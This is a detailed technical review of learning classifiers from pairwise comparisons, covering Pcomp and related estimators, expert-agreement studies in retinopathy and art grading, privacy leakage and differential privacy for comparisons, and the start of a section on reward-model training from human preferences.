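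This works because the partner is random. The average confidence in the population is π₊, so averaging π₊ + η(x) − η(x′) over all partners leaves η(x). In the earlier example, insults have a confidence of 0.8, sarcastic remarks 0.3 and ordinary remarks 0.05, and the prior is 0.2. An insult gets a positive weight of 0.2 against another insult, 0.7 against sarcasm and 0.95 against an ordinary remark. These make up 10%, 30% and 60% of partners, so the average weight is 0.8, which matches the insult's confidence. A single weight can still be negative (an ordinary remark paired with an insult gets −0.55), so the estimator needs the same corrections as Pcomp, but it doesn't need to discard any pairs.

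Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets at the same three priors, again with five repeats. These are some of the accuracies for balanced classes:

| Method | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Optdigits | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pcomp, unbiased estimator | 71.2% | 57.8% | 70.3% | 65.1% | 67.1% |
| Pcomp, absolute value | 84.2% | 72.7% | 58.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Pcomp-Teacher | 89.3% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 89.0% | 86.0% |
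| Confidence differences, absolute value | 96.4% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary labels | 98.6% | 92.9% | 87.1% | 98.8% | 98.0% |

Pcomp-Teacher scores 9 to 15 points lower than a classifier trained on ordinary labels, and training on confidence differences closes most of that gap. In some tests, training on a tenth of the confidence-difference data matched or beat Pcomp-Teacher trained on all of its data.

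However, the confidence differences came from a classifier the researchers had first trained on ordinary labels, with the same architecture as the final one. Such a classifier gives most digits a confidence near 0 or 1. If the difference between two items is 0.98, one must have a confidence of at least 0.98 and the other at most 0.02, which amounts to labelling both. People probably could not give numbers this precise, or agree on them.

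Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the prior and in the reported differences. A wrong prior shifts every weight by the same amount. If the true prior is 0.5 and the assumed prior is 0.4, the average positive weight is η(x) − 0.1, and the ideal cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.6. They prove that the added error is at most proportional to the error in the prior plus the average error in the reported differences. On MNIST and Pendigits, they multiplied the prior by factors around 1 and added random noise to the differences. A prior that was 20% too low or too high reduced accuracy on some datasets, even though few digits are borderline cases that a misplaced cut-off would misclassify.

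The same study also retested Pcomp, with worse results than in 2021. At a prior of 0.2, Pcomp with ReLU scored exactly 80.0% on all eight datasets, with no variation between runs. Since 80% of the examples were negative, these networks had almost certainly learned to label everything negative. The absolute-value correction did the same, although in the 2021 experiments it had reached 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 89.8% on Fashion-MNIST at that prior. The uncorrected estimator also seems to do worse with flexible models. On USPS, a neural network scored between 67% and 75% in the new tests, while the linear model of 2021 scored about 90%. The training setups differed, but the gap is what one would expect from a loss that a network can keep lowering without limit.

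### Adding similarity labels

*Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* uses judgements of which item in each pair is more likely to be positive and whether the two items share a class. The method gives separate weights to winners and losers in similar and in dissimilar pairs. These weights are chosen to reduce to the Pcomp weights when similarity is ignored, and to the similarity method's weights when the order is ignored. The combined method can't handle balanced classes because its weights involve dividing by π₊ − π₋, which is then zero.

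At a prior of 0.7, without corrections, the accuracies on the image datasets were:

| Supervision | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 70.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 69.8% |
| Similarity alone | 83.9% | 72.2% | 88.1% | 68.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 75.6% | 84.9% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary labels | 99.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 88.7% |

Using both judgements beat comparisons alone on all eight datasets in the study and similarity alone on six. Calling everything positive would score about 70% here, so the comparisons alone achieved next to nothing. (The study did not include Pcomp-Teacher.)

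The gain from combining similarity and comparison judgements is less impressive than it looks, because the experiments derive both from the true classes. If two items have different classes and the positive one always wins, the two judgements together reveal the class of each item. At a prior of 0.7, 42% of random pairs are of this kind, or 27% of the remaining pairs if the labeller discards those that come in the wrong order. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary classifier trained on just those pairs. With real raters who compare confidences, the negative item in a dissimilar pair may win, so the judgements would no longer reveal the classes with certainty.

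### Doing without the class prior

*FastBUS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids subtracting losses. Its method handles many kinds of weak supervision by treating the true classes as unknowns and calculating how probable each is, given the network's current predictions and the weak label.

Suppose the network gives the winner of a comparison a 60% chance of being positive and the loser a 50% chance. If the two labels are treated as independent, the probability is 0.3 that both are positive, 0.3 that only the winner is, 0.2 that only the loser is, and 0.2 that neither is. The comparison rules out the case where only the loser is positive. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.8, raises the winner's chance to 75% and lowers the loser's to 37.5%. The network then trains on these probabilities as soft labels and makes new predictions, and the cycle repeats. FastBUS uses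 a faster approximation of this calculation.

Unlike the Pcomp estimator, this approach uses information about which items were compared with each other. If the loser had started with a 90% chance of being positive, the winner's chance would have risen to 94%, because beating an item that is likely to be positive is stronger evidence. The approach also doesn't need the class prior as an input, but it still assumes that a negative item never beats a positive one.

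On CIFAR-10, FastBUS did slightly better than GLWS, an earlier framework built on the same principle, and Pcomp with ReLU. FastBUS reached 73.7% and 75.4% in two settings, compared with 72.3% and 75.1% for GLWS and 71.6% and 75.0% for Pcomp with ReLU. Pcomp-Teacher reached only about 60%, although it had been the best Pcomp method in 2021 and for the most part in 2023. Because rankings reverse like this between studies, it is hard to recommend one method over another on benchmark results alone.

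The scoring makes weak methods look better than they are. Before measuring accuracy, the researchers matched the predicted groups to the true classes in whichever way fitted best. With two classes, a classifier that swaps them therefore gets credit for being right, and no method can score below 50%. This matching is necessary when learning from similarity labels but not when learning from comparisons.

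The *FastBUS* experiments also included confidence differences, with confidences from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The earlier estimator with the absolute-value correction scored 70.3% and 76.9% on CIFAR-10. The settings are not quite comparable, but the advantage over plain comparisons looks much smaller than in 2023, when the confidences came from a classifier trained on the labels being predicted.

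### Rankings and probabilities

A classifier can rank examples well and still have low accuracy if its cut-off is bad. AUC measures the ranking independently of the cut-off. In the coupled-label experiments, the uncorrected estimator, Pcomp alone, had an AUC of 0.747 on MNIST and 0.497 on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is chance. With both kinds of judgement, the AUC was 0.958 on MNIST and 0.930 on CIFAR-10. A bad cut-off therefore doesn't fully explain the uncorrected estimator's low accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it had not learned to rank at all.

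Someone who only needs a ranking could train a network directly to score winners above losers. This requires no class prior, because the contamination of the two sets doesn't change the best ranking. But the signal is weak. At a prior of 0.7 under the Pcomp labeller model, even a perfect ranking would put a random winner above a random loser only 63% of the time.

Some uses need trustworthy probabilities as well, for example when a moderator wants to review every comment with more than a 30% chance of being toxic. One can check these with the formula that Futami and Ishida derive for comparisons. If a classifier assigns probability p to every comment in some group, its average shortfall can be estimated as

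(share of winners in the group) × (1 − π₋p) − (share of losers in the group) × (π₋ + π₊p).

In the comment example with 840 pairs, 96 of the winners and 36 of the losers are insults. The expression equals 0.08 − 0.1p, which is zero at the correct probability, p = 0.8.

Futami and Ishida tested kinds of weak data other than comparisons: known positives with unlabelled items, two unlabelled sets, and positives with confidence scores. They used four tabular datasets and six types of classifier to compare the calibration error estimated from weak data with the error computed from true labels. The two errors mostly agreed for the first two kinds of data but agreed less well for confidence scores, probably because the scores came from a separate model and included its mistakes. Classifiers trained on weak data were generally less well calibrated, but adjusting them after training, again with weak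 data, often helped. The mathematics is the same for comparisons as for two unlabelled sets, so similar results seem likely if the raters behave as the model assumes.

### Where the comparisons came from

None of these studies used comparisons made by people. Feng and colleagues didn't generate pairs, because their theory treats winners and losers as two sets of single items. They took single items and gave some of them wrong labels at the predicted rates. This is a fair test of the mathematics and of how well it works with networks, but it can't show what happens when raters behave differently from the model, because the model produced the data.

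The datasets also remove a difficulty, because hardly any of their items are ambiguous. A handwritten digit is either even or odd, and a photograph shows either an animal or a vehicle. The argument for using comparisons, however, is about ambiguous items and judges with different standards. Feng and colleagues leave real problems with overlapping classes to future work.

The closest thing to real preferences is a test that Wang and colleagues ran on KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video app. They took the fraction of a video that a user watched as the confidence that the user liked it, and computed differences between videos for the same user. The measure was the hit ratio, which reflects how often a recommended list contains a relevant item:

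| Method | Hit ratio |
|---|---|
| Confidence differences, absolute value | 0.570 |
| Confidence scores for single items | 0.534 |
| Margin ranking loss | 0.476 |
| Ordinary labels | 0.469 |
| BPR | 0.464 |
| Pcomp-Teacher | 0.179 |

BPR and the margin ranking loss are standard recommendation methods that learn from the order of two items by pushing the preferred item's score above the other's. They did about as well as training on ordinary labels, so the order of two videos contained useful information that Pcomp-Teacher failed to extract. One possible reason is that Pcomp-Teacher breaks up the pairs. Another is that it is designed for two cleanly separated classes, while watch times are spread over a continuous range. However, this test measured ranking, and a recommender can rank items well without having a good cut-off between classes.

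### When raters compare confidences

The Pcomp formula assumes that labellers compare true classes. Real labellers are more likely to compare how positive the items seem, and the formula can then give a negative risk, as it did for the comments. The experiments in *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* don't have this problem because they order pairs by class, even though the theory orders them by η.

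Suppose half the items have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.1, which makes the prior 0.5. Raters always prefer an item from the high group to one from the low group, choose at random within a group, and keep every pair. Three quarters of the winners then come from the high group, as do one quarter of the losers. The Pcomp formula weights the loss for calling an item positive by the share of winners minus π₋ times the share of losers. For the high group this is 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. All the weights follow in the same way:

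| Group | Weight of ℓ(f(x), +1) in the formula | True weight | Weight of ℓ(f(x), −1) in the formula | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, η = 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.45 | −0.125 | 0.05 |
| Low, η = 0.1 | −0.125 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.45 |

Each group is half the population, so the true weights are 0.45 (half of 0.9) and 0.05 (half of 0.1). The formula implies that more than 100% of the items in the high group are positive.

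In this example the estimator still sorts the groups correctly, but it estimates the correct classifier's error rate as −25% instead of 10%. With the logistic loss, the negative weight makes the estimated loss keep falling as the high group's scores rise, so there is no best classifier. More data won't fix this, although it looks like the overfitting described earlier. The absolute-value correction stops the scores from growing, but at a probability of about 75% for the high group, when the true probability is 90%.

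The calibration formula also goes wrong when raters order the three kinds of comment by confidence. Insults are then 19% of winners and 1% of losers, and an audit would put the correct probability for insults at 1.18, where the estimated shortfall is zero, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

With unbalanced classes, the sorting itself can fail, as it did for the comments. Suppose no two items have the same confidence and raters always notice which is higher. An item that ranks above a share F of the population wins against a random partner with probability F, so at that rank there are F/(1 − F) winners per loser. The Pcomp estimator calls the item positive when this ratio exceeds (1 + π₋)/(1 + π₊), which works out as F > (1 + π₋)/3. In other words, it always flags the top (1 + π₊)/3 of the items:

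| Class prior π₊ | Share of items flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 60% |

The confidences don't affect this result. If 10% of comments are almost certainly toxic and the rest almost certainly harmless, the estimator still flags 37% of them, as long as raters can tell a slightly rude comment from a polite one. The error is smaller when raters can't see such differences, because the formula assumes that choices within a class are random. Jigsaw's raters often did choose at random between two harmless comments.

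A labeller who compares classes but reverses wrongly ordered pairs instead of discarding them causes a related but milder problem. With the formula unchanged, the ideal cut-off on η moves from one half to (1 + π₊)/3, which is 0.4 at a prior of 0.2 and 0.6 at a prior of 0.8. Only items with confidences between one half and the new cut-off are misclassified.

Wang and colleagues compared the two policies in a pilot experiment with Pcomp-Teacher. They expected reversing to be much better because it saves data, but the improvement was marginal, and they suspected that the swapped pairs had changed the distribution. Reversing does change it, raising the share of positives among winners from 67% to 75% when the classes are balanced. This should be harmless when the classes are also well separated, because Pcomp-Teacher still keeps only the top 67% of winners and so throws away some correct examples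 but keeps no wrong ones. The same protection doesn't apply to comments, because their classes overlap.

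## Do comparisons help when labels are subjective or private?

Comparisons make judges more consistent when they see the same differences between items but draw the line between the classes in different places. Studies of doctors and art experts support this, although the gain is often smaller than in the best-known figures, and comparisons can take many hours of extra work. The case that comparisons protect privacy is weaker. A single comparison reveals little about either item, but someone who already knows the class of one can sometimes deduce the class of the other with certainty.

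### Different standards, same order

Feng and colleagues describe three imaginary judges who label the same two items differently but agree on their order. In the simple model behind this example, every judge sees roughly the same quantity, such as how severe a disease looks, but has a personal threshold for calling an item positive. Comparing two items requires no threshold. Judges also agree on the order if one gives extreme scores and another keeps all scores near the middle.

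One could instead average several labels for each item, so that some judges' strictness and others' leniency cancel out, but Feng and colleagues say that many items don't get several labels in practice.

If this explanation is right, each judge should differ from the others mostly in one direction, and judges should agree much more on the order of items than on their classes. Eye doctors have tested both predictions.

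### Plus disease

Retinopathy of prematurity is a retinal disease of premature infants and a leading cause of childhood blindness. Doctors decide on treatment partly by looking for "plus disease", in which the blood vessels at the back of the eye are abnormally wide and twisted. The current international classification, as summarised in *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, also has a "pre-plus" category for vessels that look worse than normal but not bad enough for plus. There is no standard measurement of how wide or twisted the vessels must be to qualify.

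Three papers with the same main title examine how experts apply these categories. In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues asked eight experts, each with more than ten years of experience with the disease, to classify one set of 100 images and another of 34. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0 to 0.75. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it gives partial credit for near misses. When Campbell and colleagues ordered the images by average classification, they found that each expert was consistently stricter or more lenient than the others. A statistical model that used only the identity of the image and of the expert explained 82% of the variation in scores in one set and 66% in the other, so different thresholds account for much, but not all, of the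 disagreement.

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), six experts classified 34 images and also compared them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. Kappa, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.27 for the classifications (range 0.06 to 0.63). The correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.84 (range 0.74 to 0.93).

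The figures 0.27 and 0.84 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much more reliable comparing is than classifying. Kappa falls whenever experts use different thresholds, even if they see the images identically. Suppose two experts would rank ten images identically, but one diagnoses plus disease in the worst two and the other in the worst seven. They agree on five images, and chance alone would give 3.8, so kappa is only 0.19, while the correlation between their rankings is 1. Different thresholds would therefore produce low kappas, which supports the argument.

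In the same study, ranking the images by the average of six experts' classifications gave nearly the same order as the comparisons did, with a correlation of 0.92. Comparisons may therefore be less necessary when several experts' labels can be averaged. They should help most when each item has only one or two judges, which is the situation Feng and colleagues consider.

Experts' standards also change over time. *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Moleta, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) compared how experts classified the same 34 images in 2007 and in 2016. The 2016 group gave 30 of the images a higher average score, mostly because they called fewer images normal and more of them plus. The two groups' rankings still had a correlation of 0.94. A classifier trained on the 2007 labels would have had an outdated cut-off by 2016, but its ranking would still have agreed well with the experts'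 ranking.

Experts still disagree. In a study at a Tehran eye hospital, Sharafi, Ebrahimiadib and colleagues (2025, *SmartPlus*) had four experts sort 76 images into five grades. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, and the researchers too attribute the disagreement to different cut-points.

Comparing images avoids the disagreement about which infants to treat but doesn't settle it. Two doctors who rank ten infants in the same order may still disagree about how many to treat, with one choosing two and the other seven.

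*Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment* (Al-Roubaie, 2026), a pilot study of a different eye disease, goes further and claims that comparisons give more accurate diagnoses. One junior clinician graded 90 images directly and judged 3,000 pairs, doing each task twice. In direct grading, the clinician called all 90 images diseased both times, including the ten healthy ones. With comparisons, the clinician identified eight of the healthy images in the first round and all ten in the second.

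This evidence is weak because the study had one grader and only ten healthy images, and no pair contained two images of the same true grade. Each healthy image was therefore compared only with diseased ones, which made it easy to place at the bottom. Al-Roubaie gives no rule for dividing the ranking into healthy and diseased, which is the hard part of turning comparisons into a diagnosis. The study describes comparisons as more repeatable, but on this two-way split it was the direct grades that stayed the same in both rounds.

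### Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a more direct test. They took 150 Chinese paintings in three categories and had five specialists per category judge 50 paintings each on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The specialists first gave every painting a score from 1 to 5 on each of these. After a two-day break, they compared paintings from the same category in pairs, with ties allowed. These were some of the results, averaged over the categories and qualities except for the ranges and the hours:

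| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five experts' rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between two experts' rankings | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Correlation between an expert and the consensus | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Agreement on pairs beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
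| Expert hours in total | about 108 | about 7 |

Comparisons did better than ratings on every measure of agreement. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparisons help most when the criteria are vague. The experts also used the rating scale differently, even though they all had reference paintings for the score levels beside them. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

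The first three rows make comparisons look somewhat better than they are. For each quality, an expert's ranking is based on either 612 comparisons or 50 ratings, and the larger number of judgements averages out more noise. The next two rows are fairer because Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and used the same 612 pairs for both methods. But a five-point scale produces many ties, and the analysis treats a tie as a third possible answer. If one expert rates two paintings 4 and 4, and another rates them 4 and 3, that counts as a disagreement, although both might have picked the first painting if forced to choose. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the coarse scale and not from different standards. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

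The last row matters for anyone with a budget. Each expert spent about seven hours comparing and about half an hour rating. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons. For ratings, the figure was 0.791 with one expert and 0.910 with three. Three experts can do all their rating in about an hour and a half, so for the same money it may be better to hire more raters than to ask for comparisons. (The three-expert figure is a little generous, since those three make up most of the panel they are being measured against.)

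The five experts in this study were not unanimous on 58% of pairs. When a pair was repeated, individual experts gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, call comparisons "unanimous and accurate" in their example.

### Captions, and whether comparing is faster

The other recent test, in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. Eight people judged how well captions described images. Each person did three tasks ten times each: rating a single caption from 1 to 5, choosing the better match from two captioned images, and choosing the better of two captions for the same image.

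| Task | Agreement between participants | Cohen's kappa | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, converted into pairs | 85% | 0.69 | 10.2 |
| Comparing two captioned images | 95% | 0.85 | 9.5 |
| Comparing two captions for one image | 90% | 0.78 | 9.5 |

The questions were not equally hard. Based on scores in the original caption dataset, the two options differed by an average of 2.57 points when the images were different and 1.16 points when the image was the same. The ten captions that people rated one at a time differ from each other by about 1.4 points on average. Same-image comparisons are therefore closest in difficulty to the rating task, and their advantage over ratings is five percentage points. The advantage might be slightly larger in a fair test, because converting ratings into comparisons dropped any two captions that a participant had rated equally, and those are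 the hardest to order. But with eight people and ten questions, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

Comparing captioned images saved little time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Five participants were faster when comparing and three were slower. Most of the average saving came from one person who rated slowly, and without that person the averages are 9.0 and 8.9 seconds. Minni and colleagues point out that a comparison requires reading two captions instead of one, so the decision itself may still be quicker. They also cite an earlier study of paintings in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Zhao and colleagues' experts showed no such saving, with median times of 12 to 46 seconds for a painting and 21 to 28 seconds for a pair.

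Minni and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on either about 12,500 ratings or the same number of comparisons. Its rankings matched the human scores almost equally well (the Kendall correlation was 0.811 when trained on ratings and 0.800 when trained on comparisons). The researchers computed the comparisons from average ratings, so the result shows that a network can learn from comparisons, but not that people's own comparisons are better data.

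### Disagreements that comparisons don't remove

People can disagree about what makes an item good, as well as about how good it must be to earn a given label. Suppose one painting deserves a 5 for technique and a 2 for mood, and another deserves a 3 and a 4. An expert who gives technique 70% of the weight and mood 30% scores the paintings 4.1 and 3.3, while an expert who reverses the weights scores them 2.9 and 3.7. The two experts prefer different paintings, so asking for comparisons instead of scores won't remove their disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked about five separate qualities partly to avoid this problem, but their experts still often disagreed.

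The same thing may happen with plus disease, since one doctor might look mainly at the width of the vessels and another at how twisted they are. Sharafi and colleagues found signs that vessel density also influences experts, although it isn't part of the definition. With toxic comments, if a third of readers consider slurs worse than threats, comparisons between the two will split two to one no matter how many the researchers collect, and a model trained on all of them will side with the majority.

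Comparisons can be noisier than labels. In Thurstone's model, a judge's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next. A label involves one such impression, and a comparison involves two. If an impression has variance σ², a comparison has noise variance 2σ². A label from a randomly chosen judge has noise variance σ² + τ², where τ² is the variance of the judges' thresholds. Comparisons are therefore less noisy only if τ is greater than σ, meaning that thresholds vary more between judges than one judge's impression of an item varies between occasions. For a single judge with a steady threshold, τ is zero and labels are less noisy. Comparisons are probably less noisy for the retinopathy experts, whose thresholds are very different.

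Fluctuations matter most when two items are close. Minni and colleagues' participants agreed less on closer pairs, and Jigsaw's raters often chose at random between two harmless comments. Choosing only easy pairs doesn't solve the problem, because repeated comparisons between, for example, a death threat and a thank-you note add no useful information.

### The number of pairs

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 paintings and about 98 million for the fourteen thousand comments in Jigsaw's contest. Nobody can judge them all, so researchers must decide which pairs to ask about and how many are enough.

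Several of the retinopathy researchers worked on the first problem. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for choosing pairs one at a time. It scores every possible pair by how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty in a model's weights, picks the highest-scoring pair, updates the uncertainty and repeats. A pair scores highly if its two items differ in features whose importance is still unclear. This procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible reduction by the same measure, but it has to score all the pairs again after each choice. Guo and colleagues avoid most of the arithmetic by using the fact that all the pairs are made from the same n items. For a dataset with 100 million pairs, this cut the running time from more than ten days to less than an hour.

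As for how many are enough, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a bound for models that score an item by a weighted sum of d features. To estimate the weights to within an error of ε, it suffices to have a number of randomly chosen comparisons proportional to

d n (log n)³ / ε².

This grows almost in proportion to n, while the number of possible pairs grows with n², but the advantage appears only for very large datasets. For 1,000 items, (log n)³ is about 330, so n(log n)³ is about 330,000 before multiplying by the number of features, and there are only about 500,000 possible pairs.

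In practice, far fewer comparisons seem to be enough. Before choosing 612 pairs per category, Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model judge all 1,225. A ranking based on half of its answers correlated at 0.986 with the ranking based on all of them, though human experts may be less consistent than the model. Minni and colleagues' network did as well with 60% of its comparisons as with all of them, and did no better with five times as many from the same captions.

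Having so many possible pairs can also be an advantage. Kadıoğlu and colleagues mention a network with 5.9 million parameters that reached an AUC of 0.92 by learning from comparisons among 80 medical images, which provide only 80 labels but can form 3,160 pairs.

### Comparing instead of revealing

The second argument for comparisons is that people may be willing to compare when they can't or won't reveal labels. Feng and colleagues note that asking for true labels can be prohibited or illegal when the data are sensitive, and suggest that comparisons might be easier to collect. They didn't test whether people are more willing to compare. Bao and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument for asking people which others share their beliefs.

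Privacy also depends on who does the comparing. In the Pcomp process, the labeller knows the true class of both items and hides the classes only from the learner. This could suit a hospital that wants to help an outside company train a classifier without handing over diagnoses, but not a survey in which people want to keep their answers from everyone. For example, two strangers who want to know which of them has the higher income would ordinarily have to tell their incomes to each other or to a third person. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that cryptographic protocols can find the answer without revealing either income, but the Pcomp process doesn't include one.

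### What one comparison reveals

Suppose the hospital publishes a list of winners and losers, produced by the Pcomp process, in which "positive" means having the disease. From the noise rates in the earlier analysis, a positive item wins with probability 1/(1 + π₊), and a negative item wins with probability π₋/(1 + π₋). The ratio between these numbers measures how strongly a win suggests that a patient is positive. A similar ratio measures how strongly a loss suggests the opposite:

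| Class prior π₊ | Positive item wins | Negative item wins | Ratio for a win | Ratio for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 47% | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 44% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 17% | 3.3 | 1.9 |

With balanced classes, learning that a patient won a comparison raises their chance of having the disease from 50% to 67%. With a rare disease, a win reveals very little. If 10% of patients have the disease, so do 11% of winners and 1% of losers, as the earlier table of mixtures showed. A loss is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but most people wouldn't mind others learning that.

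The leak grows if the same patient appears more than once. With balanced classes, every win against a new, randomly drawn partner doubles the odds of disease. After five wins and no losses, the odds are 32 to 1, which is a 97% chance of disease.

These figures assume that the outsider knows nothing about the other patient in the pair. Suppose Anna beat Ben and the outsider knows Ben's class. The Pcomp labeller never lets a negative item beat a positive one, so if Ben has the disease, Anna must have it too. If Ben is healthy, Anna's chance of having the disease is exactly π₊, the same as for anyone in the population. The 67% figure averages these two cases. With balanced classes, Ben has the disease in one third of pairs, and in each of those pairs anyone who knows his diagnosis also knows Anna's. Similarly, if Anna is healthy, Ben must be healthy. A chain of comparisons can expose many people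 at once. If Anna beat Ben, Ben beat Carl, and Carl's disease becomes public, then Anna and Ben are known to have it too.

Similarity labels are worse for privacy. If a label shows that two people share a belief, anyone who knows one person's belief can infer the other's. Bao and colleagues describe their question as a type of randomised response, a survey method that protects people by adding randomness to their answers, but their question adds none.

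Discarded pairs can also reveal private labels. The labeller discards a pair only when the first item is negative and the second is positive, so anyone who sees the original ordered pairs and notices that one is missing from the published data learns both classes. With balanced classes, this happens to a quarter of all pairs drawn. Reversing these pairs instead of discarding them doesn't help if the original order is visible, because only pairs with those classes are reversed.

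### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal standard designed to hold no matter what an outsider already knows. Take any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in S).

Under differential privacy with parameter ε, changing one person's data can't make any outcome more than exp(ε) times as likely. If ε is 0, the output doesn't depend on that person's data, and larger values allow more information about them to leak. In label differential privacy, the items are public and only their labels need protection.

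The Pcomp process doesn't meet this standard for any ε. Suppose Ben has the disease. The output "Anna beat Ben" has a positive probability if Anna has it too and zero probability if she is healthy, so no finite ε can bound their ratio. The same problem arises outside the Pcomp model whenever a class is defined by a threshold on the quantity being compared. For example, if Anna earns more than Ben, and Ben is known to be a high earner, then Anna is one too.

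### Adding chance, and what it costs

Randomised response provides the missing protection. Stanley Warner introduced it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In one version, each person secretly tosses two coins, gives the opposite of the true answer if both land heads, and tells the truth otherwise. Nobody can be sure whether any one answer is true, but researchers know the rate of false answers, so they can correct the overall result.

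The same trick works for comparisons if each rater reports the answer they prefer with probability p and the other answer otherwise. The report "A won" then has probability p if the rater prefers A and 1 − p if not, so the method is private with exp(ε) = p/(1 − p). If a share s of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the share reporting A will be about ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). Subtracting 1 − p from the reported share and dividing by 2p − 1 gives an estimate of s.

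For example, if 700 of 1,000 raters prefer A and each tosses two coins, about 600 will report A. The correction, (0.6 − 0.25)/0.5, gives the true share of 0.7 on average. But dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error in the reported share, and matching the precision of 1,000 raters who don't toss coins would take about 4,600 who do.

In general, when raters are nearly evenly split, privacy multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(2p − 1)²:

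| ε | True winner reported | Comparisons needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 times as many |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times as many |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times as many |

When raters mostly agree, the coin tosses increase the number of comparisons needed by a larger factor, because they add noise to data that had very little. If 95% of raters prefer A and ε is 1, the factor is about 20 instead of 4.7.

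A modified Pcomp labeller could protect patients in this way. It would keep every pair, name the positive patient as the winner if the classes differ, choose at random if they are the same, and then swap winner and loser with probability 1/4. If Ben has the disease, the output "Anna beat Ben" has a probability of 1/2 if Anna has it and 1/4 if she doesn't. If Ben is healthy, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/2. The ratio is at most 2 in both cases, and also for the output "Ben beat Anna". We found a ratio of 2 earlier for a single win with balanced classes, but here the limit holds whatever the outsider knows about Ben. This limit is for one comparison per patient, and a patient who takes part in five could face a ratio of 2⁵ = 32.

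A classifier can still learn from these pairs. With balanced classes, the random swaps reduce the share of positives among winners from 75% to 62.5% and raise it among losers from 25% to 37.5%. Using the new shares in the formula for two unlabelled sets makes the risk estimator unbiased again. But the gap between the two shares is half as large, so the classifier needs roughly four times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

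For reward models, the private information is usually the rater's opinion and not the class of an item. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study this case for a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, with raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model. If raters randomise their own answers, n comparisons give an extra error proportional to

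√(d/n) / (exp(ε) − 1).

The ordinary error also shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so privacy makes the error larger by a constant factor but doesn't change the rate. Alternatively, a company can collect the true answers and add noise only to the finished model. The extra error then shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn), though it grows faster with the number of features. With enough comparisons, this extra error becomes negligible next to the ordinary error, but raters have to trust the company with their real opinions.

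Both versions protect only the choice between two responses. If a user asks a chatbot about a medical problem and picks the better of two answers, label privacy hides which answer the user picked but not the question.

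## How do comparisons train a reward model?

A reward model learns from people who choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Unlike Pcomp, it keeps each pair together, because its training depends on the difference between the two responses' scores.

### From a prompt to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward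 model trained on it overfitted in a single pass. The team prevented this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together in one training step.

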